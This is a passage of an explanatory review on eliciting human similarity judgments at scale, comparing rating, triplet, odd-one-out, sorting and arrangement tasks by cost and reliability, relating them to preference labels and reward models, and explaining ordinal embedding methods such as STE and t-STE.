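# The cost and reliability of eliciting human conceptual structure at scale

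## Similarity judgments, conceptual structure and preference labels

A similarity judgment is a person's answer to a question about how alike two or more items are. Psychologists have collected such answers for decades. People cannot simply report how their own concepts are organized, but they can say, quickly and without training, that a dog is more like a wolf than like a toaster. A statistical model can turn many such answers into a map of the concepts behind them. Crowdsourcing websites now let researchers ask thousands of people these questions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the answers to check whether a machine groups things as people do, and sometimes to make it do so.

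AI developers already buy preference labels in bulk. Each label records which of two AI outputs a person thinks is better. Similarity judgments and preference labels both cost money and are collected a click at a time, so anyone with a budget for human answers needs to know what information each provides.

### Conceptual structure

Given a dog, a wolf, a lizard, a leaf and a toaster, most people would put the dog and the wolf close together, the lizard at some distance from both, the leaf further away because it is alive but not an animal, and the toaster by itself. "Conceptual structure" here means which things a person treats as alike, and along which dimensions. A dimension is a property that items have to a greater or lesser degree, such as being animal-like. The choice of dimension can greatly change which things seem alike. For example, someone who sorts by what is found in a house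 would move the dog towards the toaster and away from the wolf.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, describes human concepts as a hierarchy that runs from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, to coarse ones, such as between animals and everything else. Computer vision models often miss the coarse distinctions. One standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

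A similarity matrix is a table that records the pattern, with one similarity value for every pair of items. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same thing).

| | dog | wolf | lizard | leaf | toaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| wolf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| lizard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| leaf | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
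| toaster | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is trivial, so if the lower half mirrors the upper half, only ten of the 25 cells carry distinct information. Most methods assume this symmetry, but Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, point out that people may judge a wolf's likeness to a dog differently from a dog's likeness to a wolf, and they offer a test for this asymmetry.

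An embedding compresses such a table by placing the n items as points in a d-dimensional space, with similar items close together. The five items fit fairly well in two dimensions (d = 2), with one axis running from manufactured to living and the other from plant-like to animal-like. Nobody has to name the axes beforehand. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) fitted an embedding to people's answers about THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. They recognised dimensions such as "colorful" and "animal-related" only after fitting it.

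A neural network turns every input into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists can be used to measure how similar the inputs are to the network. Researchers can therefore build one table of similarities from people's answers and another from the network, and correlate the two. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term representational alignment for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree.

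### Triplet comparisons and odd-one-out judgments

The obvious way to fill the table is to ask people to rate how similar two things are, such as a dog and a lizard, from 1 to 7. Two other questions can be answered without numbers.

In a triplet comparison a person sees a reference item r and two others, x and y, and says which of the two is more like r. Write D(r, x) for how dissimilar x seems from r. People do not always give the same answer twice, so Victor and colleagues work with the probability of each choice, and they assume that

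$$P(\text{person picks } x) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad D(r,x) < D(r,y).$$

The assumption is modest because it does not specify how much nearer x is, or how quickly the probability rises as the difference between the two distances grows.

In an odd-one-out judgment a person sees three items, none of them marked as the reference, and picks the least similar. Show someone the dog, the wolf and the toaster, and the toaster goes. The person has then found dog and wolf to be the closest pair, from which two things follow:

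$$D(\text{dog},\text{wolf}) < D(\text{dog},\text{toaster})$$

$$D(\text{wolf},\text{dog}) < D(\text{wolf},\text{toaster})$$

Each line is a triplet comparison, one with the dog as reference and one with the wolf. The third possible comparison has the toaster as reference (is a toaster more like a dog or a wolf?), and the odd-one-out judgment doesn't answer it. So one odd-one-out judgment gives two triplet comparisons. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a method for teaching robots what people care about, uses this conversion by entering every answer into its training objective twice, once with each of the two similar items as the reference.

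The conversion requires, as Victor and colleagues state, that each comparison not depend on what else is on the screen. But in an odd-one-out question, the third item affects how people compare the other two. People would group a dog and a lizard as animals if the third item were a toaster, but would pick the lizard as the odd one out if it were a wolf. Researchers deal with this by varying the third item and averaging. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and neural networks process pictures of objects, defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials, across different third objects, in which people left them together. If people answer as expected on the five items, dog and lizard stay together when the third item is the leaf or the toaster but not when it is the wolf, so their similarity is 2/3. Dog and wolf always stay together and get 3/3, while lizard and leaf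 stay together only when the third item is the toaster and get 1/3.

Some sets of three have no obvious odd one out. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts "cat, dog, candelabra", where nearly anyone would pick the candelabra, with "knife, table, candelabra", where each item is a defensible choice. People will disagree on sets like the second, so no model can predict every answer, however carefully it is fitted.

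### How many questions there are

A set of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each item pairs with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. It contains n(n−1)(n−2)/6 sets of three, because each set of three can be ordered in six ways. Doubling the number of items therefore multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of sets of three by about eight.

| Items | Pairs | Sets of three |
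|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 280,840 |
| 1,854 | 1,717,731 | 1,060,412,604 |
| 50,000 | about 1.25 billion | about 20.8 trillion |

One person can judge the similarity of five items in a single sitting. For the 1,854 objects in THINGS, Hebart and colleagues calculate that a full similarity matrix would require 1.06 billion odd-one-out judgments. Even at a fast pace of five seconds per judgment, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 700 years. That would provide only one answer to each question, and people disagree about which object is the odd one out among, for example, a knife, a table and a candelabra.

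By machine learning standards, 1,854 is not a large number either. *Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 50,000 images, which form the 1.25 billion pairs in the table, and notes that most human similarity datasets stop at a few thousand objects. The study collected about five ratings per pair to average out differences between raters, so it used only 100 audio clips and 100 video clips for that part of the work. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), the first studies of concepts relied on pairwise judgments and ratings of explicit features, which scaled too poorly to cover more than a small fraction of what people know.

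Researchers don't need to collect every similarity judgment, because the judgments constrain one another. If a dog is close to a wolf, and the wolf is far from a toaster, then the dog cannot be close to the toaster. An embedding uses these constraints, so placing 1,854 objects in, say, fifty dimensions takes only 92,700 numbers, compared with 1.7 million pairs and a billion sets of three. Marjieh and colleagues note that, depending on the assumptions, the classical methods need anywhere from the order of n log n judgments to the order of n³. For 1,854 objects, ignoring constants, that is a range from about 20,000 judgments to six billion. This range is too wide to budget from, and narrowing it takes both theory and experience with real data.

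### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two AI outputs a person thinks is better. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which pet would suit a small flat. Output A recommends an elderly dog, and output B recommends a wolf. The person who labels the pair marks A as chosen and B as rejected.

Developers use many such labels to train a reward model to score outputs as people would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns a prompt and an output into one number. The developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well.

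To get from choices to scores, they need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a positive strength p and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

If the dog answer has strength 9 and the wolf answer strength 1, nine people in ten should prefer the dog. It is more convenient to work with scores r that can take any value, positive or negative. Writing p as e^r gives

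$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Strengths of 9 and 1 correspond to scores about 2.2 apart. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A reward model of this type can therefore rank outputs, but its zero point is arbitrary, and a score on its own is no evidence that an output is good.

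Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty across the labelled pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose the dog, a model that assigned it a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.1, while a model that assigned it 0.1 receives a penalty of about 2.3.

If output C recommends a toaster, it also loses to A, and a reward model may give B and C similarly low scores. But people would see B and C as different mistakes, because B's wolf is a dangerous pet and C's toaster is not a pet. Preference labels record which output a person thinks is better, while similarity judgments record which things a person considers the same sort, without ranking them. For example, we could know that people class stealing sweets with stealing bicycles without knowing that they object to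 either.

Bobu and colleagues show how to combine similarity judgments with preference labels. In their example, a home robot carries a mug of coffee. Some days the owner wants it to keep the mug low over the table, in case it slips. On other days the owner wants the mug held well clear, because steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors. The owner's preferences change from day to day, but the features they depend on (height above the table, distance from the laptop) do not. The researchers therefore start by asking people which two of three robot movements are most alike, and fit an embedding to the answers. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model that takes the embedding as its input. Some participants in their user study struggled to weigh one feature against another when judging similarity, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity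 answers may contain some preference.

### The alignment argument

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers in the field want similarity data because people can correct a system in only a few situations, and what it does elsewhere depends on which situations it treats as similar. A system that groups situations as people do may therefore generalise a correction as people would. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that is penalised for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to stop stealing candy and to avoid other acts the owner considers similar, preferably before it has tried them. If the robot associates the penalty with candy, it may stop buying candy but continue to steal. If it groups acts as its owner does, one penalty may deter it from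 many of those other acts as well.

The argument assumes that training a machine on one thing also affects how it treats other things it represents as similar. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, where they could partly predict from a language model's internal activations how training it on one value would shift others. The argument also assumes that the machine's groupings differ from ours, since otherwise there would be nothing to fix. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) cite an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. Training such a system to avoid wolves would make it avoid snow instead.

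Researchers disagree about how much value alignment depends on shared concepts. Rane and colleagues hold that shared concepts have to come before shared values. They note that a young child who thinks the taller glass holds more juice will have trouble agreeing with an adult on a fair division, however much both want to be fair. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) makes the same claim, on the ground that what people can value depends on the concepts they are using. Wynn and colleagues make the weaker claim that representational alignment is helpful but not sufficient. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* argues that agreement between representations is neither required for good behaviour nor a guarantee of it, because two systems can behave alike while working quite differently inside, as two sorting algorithms return the same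 list by different routes. The case for collecting the data still holds, because it rests on how a system responds to a few corrections, and its starting representation affects that response.

A harder question is whether the similarity people report should determine which other cases a correction applies to. Nearly everyone judges dogs and wolves to be similar, but very few would conclude that they should allow a wolf whatever they allow a dog.

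## Which question to ask people

People who think a dog is like a wolf can show it by giving the pair a high similarity rating, picking a toaster as the odd one out of the three, putting the two animals in one pile, or dragging their pictures close together on a screen. The choice of task affects how long data collection takes and how much information each answer provides. It can also affect which items come out as similar. This section compares the workloads for a set of 32 items, which has 496 pairs.

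### Rating pairs

In pairwise rating, a participant rates the similarity of each pair of items, usually from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9, so 32 items take 496 ratings. Each rating fills one cell of the similarity matrix, with no model to fit first.

The scale is the weak point of pairwise similarity ratings. A participant who has given dog and lizard 8 out of 9 has little room to rate dog and wolf higher. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, warn that people may also come to use the scale differently over a long session, because their earlier answers are no longer in view. Researchers can reduce both problems by showing participants the whole set beforehand, as in *Food, mammals, & countries*, where people looked through all 80 items before rating any pair. They can also keep every item on screen throughout and highlight the two to rate.

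People also stretch the scale to fit whatever set they are judging. Nosofsky and Osth (2026), in *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, wanted to know whether apples resemble one another more than lamps do. Someone who rates only apples and then only lamps may use the full scale for each, which would hide the difference, so they switched at random between 36 categories from trial to trial. They collected 98,280 ratings of 2,808 pairs from 273 students, about 35 ratings per pair. Apples averaged 5.6 out of 9 and lamps 3.6. The evidence that switching worked is indirect. A memory model built on the ratings predicted reasonably well how often people falsely recognised pictures from each category.

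Nosofsky and Osth did not ask people to rate pairs as dissimilar as an apple and a lamp. If they had, people would have given almost any two apples the highest similarity rating, and the differences among apples would have been lost. Anyone planning a study that needs both fine and coarse distinctions from one rating scale faces the same difficulty.

### Choosing and ranking

Triplet comparisons and odd-one-out judgments don't use a rating scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that participants don't have to interpret numbers in the same way, or even be able to say how similar two things seem to them.

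The number of possible questions is much larger, though. In a triplet comparison, any of the n items can be the reference and any two of the others can be the choices, so there are n(n−1)(n−2)/2 questions, or 14,880 for 32 items. The same items form 4,960 odd-one-out questions. Each answer also contains less information than a rating, because it gives an order without an amount. People will remove the toaster from "dog, wolf, toaster" and the lizard from "dog, wolf, lizard", but it takes other questions to show that the toaster is much further from the dog than the lizard is. In an odd-one-out question, whether people keep two items together also depends on the third item.

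*A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances* (2024) describes a pilot of all three tasks on recorded speech. Judges found the two choice tasks easier and seemed to agree more on them. The researchers still chose rating because it gives more information for training models and they thought perceptive, well-trained judges could handle it. That reasoning applies better to a few trained judges than to thousands of people recruited online.

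Asking people to rank items yields more comparisons per screen. In *A Psychophysics Paradigm for the Collection and Analysis of Similarity Judgments* (2022), participants saw one animal name surrounded by eight others and clicked the eight in order from most to least similar to the central one. Victor and colleagues note that a ranking of m items contains one triplet comparison for every pair, or m(m−1)/2 in all, so a ranking of eight contains 28. With 37 animal names, 222 screens produced 5,994 comparisons, about a quarter of the 23,310 possible.

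Those 28 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who puts the wolf before the lizard and the lizard before the toaster has already put the wolf before the toaster. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and it takes a little over 15 yes-or-no answers to tell that many apart, so a screen gives at most about as much information as 15 independent comparisons. At the planned pace of 111 screens an hour, that is still about one comparison every two seconds.

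The design also repeats some comparisons alongside different items to test whether context changes the answer. For the animal names, the effect was negligible. However, each participant had to complete ten one-hour sessions, because the researchers repeated every screen five times to measure how consistently each person chose. They recommend the method for sets of roughly 19 to 49 items.

### Sorting into piles

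In free sorting, participants put the items into as many piles as they like. This takes only one placement per item, but each person's result records only whether two items share a pile. If the dog, the wolf and the lizard are in the same pile, the lizard counts as being as close to the dog as the wolf is. Kriegeskorte and Mur add that a pile's meaning can shift during sorting if the participant compares new items with whichever one is on top. Averaging over many people gives somewhat finer similarity estimates, because the share of people who put two items together can take many values.

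Hierarchical sorting gives gradation within one person's answers. The participant merges the two most similar items, then the next most similar items or groups, until everything is in one group. If g groups remain after the merge that first brings two items together, their dissimilarity is

$$1 - \frac{g}{n}.$$

With the five items from the previous section, the dog and the wolf merge first. This leaves four groups, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The lizard joins them at 0.4, the leaf at 0.6 and the toaster at 0.8. Because the leaf joined all three animals at once, it is as far from the lizard as from the dog, whatever the participant thinks. There are only n−1 merges, but the participant has to look over all the remaining groups before each one, so the time grows roughly with n², as it does for ratings.

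Giordano, Guastavino and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Methods for Collecting and Modeling Dissimilarity Data*, compared ratings with hierarchical and free sorting. They divided 120 people into six groups of 20, and each group used one method on one set of 20 sounds. One set was recognisable sounds made by living things, and the other was synthetic tones. For the recognisable sounds, rating took 33 minutes on average, hierarchical sorting 26 and free sorting 15. For the tones, the times were 21, 17 and 17 minutes.

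The faster methods were less reliable than ratings. When the researchers repeatedly drew two groups of participants and compared their averages, ratings agreed best between groups and free sorts worst. Ratings were also by far the most accurate for the tones, which the researchers had built from three known acoustic settings, so they could compare people's answers with the actual distances between the settings. Averaged over participants, ratings and free sorts shared about 61% of their variance, so the two methods would give related but different maps.

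Some of this gap may be specific to sound. Each sound appears in 19 pairs, so raters heard it at least 19 times, while sorters had to play it only a few times. Giordano and colleagues suggest that the extra listening made the ratings more stable. People can take in a screen of pictures at a glance, so the gap may be smaller for pictures.

Giordano and colleagues recommend sorting only when strictly necessary. They estimate from a model of task times that sorting saves little time below about 30 items, and for larger sets they prefer to spread the ratings over several days. Their second choice is truncated hierarchical sorting, in which people first make a small number of piles and then merge them step by step. When they discarded the early merges from their participants' full sorts, the remaining data retained more than 95% of the variance, even with fewer than half as many starting groups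 as sounds. However, no participants performed the truncated task.

### Arranging items on a screen

In spatial arrangement, the participant drags pictures around a screen until the distances between them match how dissimilar they seem. Each move changes one picture's distance to all the others, so 32 placements yield all 496 distances. The drawback is that a flat screen can't represent every set of judgments. Three pictures can be equally far apart if they form a triangle, but a fourth can't be placed at that same distance from all three. A participant who finds four pictures equally dissimilar therefore has to misreport at least one distance.

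*A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating* (Verheyen, White and Storms, 2020) reports three studies with 48 students each. Students saw the whole set on screen during both tasks, to make the comparison fair. In the first study, each student rated two of four categories (birds, vehicles, vegetables and sports) and arranged the other two, with 16 pictures per category. Rating the 120 pairs in a category took 7.4 minutes on average, and arranging the 16 pictures took 3.1.

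The averaged ratings were more reliable, at 0.96 against 0.88. Reliability here means how well the averages from one random half of the participants match those from the other half, with a correction for the halving. To raise an observed reliability ρ_O to a desired level ρ_D, the number of participants has to grow by a factor of

$$k = \frac{\rho_D\,(1-\rho_O)}{\rho_O\,(1-\rho_D)}.$$

Across the four categories, k averaged about 3.5, so matching the reliability of 24 people rating pictures would take 84 people arranging them. Arranging is quicker per person, but the total would be nearly four and a half hours, compared with about three for rating. Verheyen and colleagues estimate that the totals are about equal if a reliability of 0.80 is enough. With 32 birds, rating took 23 minutes per person and arranging took seven, but matching the raters' reliability would have taken 77 arrangers,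 so both methods came to about nine hours. The researchers expect arranging to take less total time for larger sets.

Raters can also skip pairs. When each student rated a random half of the pairs for 16 vegetables, the task took just over three minutes, about as long as an arrangement. Reliability was 0.89 for the ratings and 0.86 for the arrangement.

Arrangement also makes data look like a map even when people's concepts are organised differently. On a map, only items at opposite edges are very far apart. In a set made up of distinct kinds, most pairs are far apart and only a few are close. Individual ratings of the birds, vehicles, vegetables and sports showed this pattern of distinct kinds, but individual arrangements of the same pictures looked like maps. Averaging over people mostly corrected this, probably because different people used the screen for different dimensions. In the first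 study, the averages from the two tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.95. Verheyen and colleagues therefore advise against using arrangement to study individuals or to find out what kind of structure a set of concepts has. Most participants did find arrangement more pleasant and less tiring than rating.

Kriegeskorte and Mur designed multi-arrangement because a single arrangement on a flat screen can represent similarity in only two dimensions. The participant first arranges the whole set. An algorithm then picks a smaller group of items whose distances are still uncertain, typically ones placed close together, because placement errors are larger relative to small distances. The participant spreads this group over the full screen, and the process repeats until time runs out. Since each group is spread to fill the screen, only the ratios between distances are comparable across arrangements, so the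 software rescales each arrangement before averaging. A more elaborate version adjusts the estimated distances until they predict the arrangements people made.

In a test with four volunteers and 12 shapes, the method's results correlated at 0.93 between two days, and at 0.85 to 0.89 with two tasks in which people judged every pair separately. Those two tasks correlated at 0.96 with each other. A test this small, using simple shapes, is weak evidence of how the method performs on concepts. In their third study, Verheyen and colleagues tried a simpler version in which people made six arrangements, each of a random half of the set. For 32 birds, it took about as long as rating half the pairs (12 to 13 minutes) and was about as reliable (0.88 against 0.89), but the map-like pattern in individual data remained. The adaptive version might do better because its algorithm focuses on clusters instead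 of choosing halves at random.

Arrangement has a clear advantage over rating pairs for very large sets. *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database* (Robbins, Hout and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,200 images by showing 36 at a time, which gives 630 distances per screen. Showing each of the 719,400 pairs together at least three times took 4,563 screens, while rating each pair three times would have taken more than two million answers.

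Separate arrangements have the same problem as separate blocks of ratings, in that people may spread out apples as widely as lamps. *SOLID* had people arrange 201 sets of everyday objects separately. It then had people rate pairs that were equally far apart within their own sets, and used those ratings to put all the sets on one scale. This method can make many arrangements comparable with a small number of ratings.

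### Do the tasks measure the same thing?

Researchers can also measure similarity without asking for an opinion. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people looked for the one different object in a display and pressed a key to show which side it was on. A wolf among dogs takes longer to find than a toaster among dogs, so the researchers used one divided by the response time as the distance between two objects. Covering all 496 pairs of 32 objects still takes at least one trial per pair. The times were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the averages of two halves of the participants.

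Consistent answers can still measure different things. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) ran eight tasks with 100 online participants each: pairwise ratings, pile sorting, single and multiple arrangement, odd-one-out judgments, a sequential choice task, timed visual search, and timed same-or-different judgments. They used three sets of stimuli, from natural objects in scenes to abstract shapes. For the natural objects, they compared the results with neural network representations and an embedding based on meaning.

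Response-time tasks mainly captured what the objects looked like, sorting tasks mainly captured what they meant, and choice tasks captured both. The differences between tasks shrank with more abstract stimuli, which have less meaning to sort by. The researchers also measured each task's reliability and efficiency, but their conference abstract gives no figures, so Giordano and Verheyen's numbers are still the best for choosing between tasks on cost.

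The finding is a reason to avoid response-time tasks with photographs when collecting conceptual structure. It also means that the large odd-one-out collections mix appearance with meaning. A wolf and a grey rug might be judged somewhat more similar because both are grey and furry, which may be useful in data for a vision model but a problem in data about concepts.

### Similar in what respect?

A more direct way to control what people judge is to tell them. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, gave 695 students sets of three drawn from the same 190 objects, with one of three instructions. Some students picked the two items that looked most alike. Others picked the two most alike as concepts, thinking about what each is for and how one would use it. The rest picked the two they would be most likely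 to find together. For a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the conceptual answer is the two birds, while the answer for location is the chick and the tractor, since both belong on a farm.

Three of the six groups saw pictures and three saw only words. When the researchers mapped the six sets of results by similarity, the picture and word versions of each instruction lay close together, so the instruction seems to have mattered more than the format.

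Participants do not always follow such instructions. Ansteeg, Leoné and Dijkstra (2022), in *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon*, had 73 people arrange the same 70 Dutch nouns three times, by meaning, by sound and by spelling. *Trommel* (drum) belongs with *viool* (violin) by meaning but with *schommel* (swing) by sound. Ten of the 73 misunderstood the instructions or sorted on the wrong basis in at least one session, and the researchers had to discard their data. People also found word forms harder to sort than meanings, and agreed less about them. Kim and colleagues guarded against such mistakes with worked examples, practice trials with feedback, and five questions that had an obvious answer under the right instruction, which is little extra work compared with losing one participant in seven.

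The alternative is to leave the question open. *Food, mammals, & countries* used deliberately vague instructions to avoid steering people towards, say, appearance over meaning. Participants may then differ in what they decide matters. In the pilot with recorded speech, one judge thought his answers depended heavily on how fast people spoke, and another thought hers depended on how the utterances ended. Averaging their answers mixes these criteria in a way neither judge had in mind.

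How much an open question misses depends on the items. For materials seen in motion, *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* reports a correlation of 0.81 between direct similarity judgments and ratings of five named properties, so the open question captured most of what the named ones did. For everyday objects, by contrast, *Assessing psychological, neural and AI-based representational geometries across multiple similarity properties* reports that pairwise ratings of 280 objects on eight properties formed three separate spaces. General similarity shared one space with several object features, colour had its own, and emotional appraisals, such as how frightening a thing is, formed the third.

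An open similarity question will mostly miss how much more a wolf frightens people than a dog does. Measuring that difference requires asking specifically about fear, and each property asked about requires another full round of ratings. Comparing every pair of 280 objects takes 39,060 ratings for one round and more than 312,000 for eight.

These choices affect any system trained on the answers. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected similarity judgments of medical pathology images and household items in different rating contexts, then trained computer vision models on them. The models' performance differed widely between contexts. A dataset of similarity judgments is therefore hard to reuse safely without the exact instructions and a record of what else was on the screen.

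### Choosing a task

The item numbers in this table are rough and mostly reflect the sizes that researchers have tried.

| Purpose | Number of items | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individuals, or an unknown kind of structure | Up to about 30 | Pairwise rating with the whole set in view; half the pairs if time is short |
| Detailed data from a few committed people | About 20 to 50 | Ranking eight items around a reference |
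| A group average, with limited time per person | About 30 to 100 | Multi-arrangement |
| A group average for a large picture collection | Hundreds to about 1,200 | Arrangements of overlapping subsets |
| Broad categories, quickly | More than 30 | Free sorting, or truncated hierarchical sorting |
| Appearance and meaning together, from many untrained people | Hundreds or thousands | Odd-one-out judgments on a sample of the possible sets |
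| Visual likeness alone | About 30 | Timed visual search |

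## Turning the answers into distances between concepts

To turn similarity judgments into distances, researchers give each item a point on a map, calculate how well the map predicts people's answers, and move the points to improve the predictions. Many methods work this way, differing mainly in how they convert distances into predictions and how heavily they penalise wrong ones.

### From distances to probabilities

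Let $x_i$ be the position of item i. The squared distance between items i and j is then

$$D_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\|^2.$$

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, model the answer to a triplet comparison as

$$P(\text{person says } i \text{ is more like } j \text{ than } k) = f(D_{ij} - D_{ik}).$$

Here f is the link function, which converts the difference between two squared distances into a probability. It equals one half when j and k are equally far from i, and rises towards 1 as k moves further away. Victor and colleagues assumed only that people pick the nearer item more than half the time. The link function adds how much more. A common choice is the logistic function:

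$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D_{ij} - D_{ik}}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, with each item's closeness to the reference, $-D$, as its score.

Suppose the dog is at (0, 0) on a flat map, the wolf at (1, 0) and the lizard at (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 from dog to wolf and 2 from dog to lizard, so the probability that someone calls the dog more like the wolf is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1-2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.37} \approx 0.73.$$

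With a toaster at (0, 3) in place of the lizard, the squared distance is 9 and the probability rises to 0.9997.

As with a reward model, the penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Here the penalty is 0.31 for "wolf" and 1.31 for "lizard". The software then moves each point in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. After the answer "wolf", a step of size 0.1 moves the wolf to (0.95, 0), the lizard to (1.05, 1.05) and the dog to (0, −0.05), which raises the probability of "wolf" to 0.81. The answer "lizard" would move the points in the opposite direction, nearly three times as far, because the model gave it a lower probability.

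The points stop moving when the pushes on them cancel. At the original positions, this happens if 73 people in 100 answer "wolf", so the distances depend on how often people disagree. If everybody always answered "wolf", spreading the points further apart would always improve the fit, and the researcher would have to limit the size of the map.

Shifting, rotating or mirroring a map changes none of its distances, so the answers can't determine its orientation, and its axes have no particular meaning. If only the order of the distances matters, the scale is arbitrary too. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) considers maps on the surface of a sphere, whose radius sets the scale, so only rotation and reflection are left undetermined.

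### The main fitting methods

Pairwise ratings already come as numbers, but people use rating scales so differently that often only the order of the numbers is reliable. Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal developed non-metric multidimensional scaling for such data in the 1960s. It looks for positions whose distances follow the order of the rated dissimilarities $\delta_{ij}$, by minimising a quantity called stress:

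$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\sum_{ij} \left(\|x_i - x_j\| - \theta(\delta_{ij})\right)^2}{\sum_{ij} \|x_i - x_j\|^2}.$$

The function θ can have any shape as long as it never decreases. For example, it could turn dissimilarity ratings of 1, 2 and 7 into distances of 1, 3 and 3.5. The software alternates between moving the points and refitting θ.

*Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling*, by Agarwal, Lanckriet and colleagues, presents a method that can use an incomplete and contradictory set of comparisons, which the original non-metric scaling cannot. The method penalises a map when the squared distance to the chosen item is not smaller than the squared distance to the rejected one by at least 1. A second penalty, on the overall spread of the points, favours maps with few dimensions.

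*Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (Tamuz, Liu and colleagues, 2011) uses the ratio of the two squared distances instead of their difference, because many human senses respond to ratios. With a ratio, doubling the size of the map doesn't change the probabilities. To keep the fit stable, the method adds a small constant μ to every squared distance and gives all the items' vectors the same length.

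Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) uses the logistic model above. *Stochastic Triplet Embedding* (van der Maaten and Weinberger, 2012) introduced it along with t-STE, a heavy-tailed version in which probabilities approach 0 and 1 much more slowly as distances grow. The Python library cblearn includes both. Soft ordinal embedding, from *Local Ordinal Embedding* (2014), also requires a margin, but it uses ordinary distances and squares the shortfall.

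The table gives each method's penalty for a single answer, where a is the squared distance from the reference to the item the person chose and b is the squared distance to the other item. The last three columns take the dog as the reference and use the positions above.

| Method | Penalty for one answer | Wolf over lizard | Wolf over toaster | Toaster over wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised non-metric scaling | max(0, 1 + a − b) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
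| Crowd kernel (μ = 0) | −log[b / (a + b)] | 0.41 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| STE | log(1 + e^(a − b)) | 0.31 | 0.0003 | 8.0 |
| t-STE in two dimensions | −log[(1 + b) / (2 + a + b)] | 0.51 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Soft ordinal embedding | max(0, 1 + √a − √b)² | 0.34 | 0 | 9 |

The last column shows the effect of someone clicking the wrong picture. Under STE, that one mistake adds as much to the total penalty as about 25 ordinary "wolf over lizard" answers, but under t-STE it adds less than four answers' worth. STE's penalty keeps growing as predictions get worse because the method adds up logarithms of probabilities. Van der Maaten and Weinberger describe the penalty for badly wrong predictions as nearly constant, which is true of the probability but not of its logarithm. A researcher with careless participants should therefore remove their data before using STE, or use t-STE.

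t-STE also keeps pulling similar items together and pushing dissimilar ones apart after the map already agrees with the answers. In one test, van der Maaten and Weinberger used 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 100,000 comparisons that a program had generated from the pixels. On two-dimensional maps, every method predicted between 63% and 66% of the comparisons it had not seen. But a picture's nearest neighbour was a different digit 66% of the time on the t-STE map and more than 80% of the time on the others. Equally good predictions can therefore come from quite different maps. The tight clusters on a t-STE map are useful for finding groups, but they are partly a product of the method, so the gaps between them are poor evidence of how far apart people's concepts are.

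In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2023) systematically evaluated ordinal embedding methods because nobody had compared the many published ones fairly and thoroughly. Inventors' tests of their own methods, such as the one with handwritten digits, therefore call for some caution.

### Few answers and low training error

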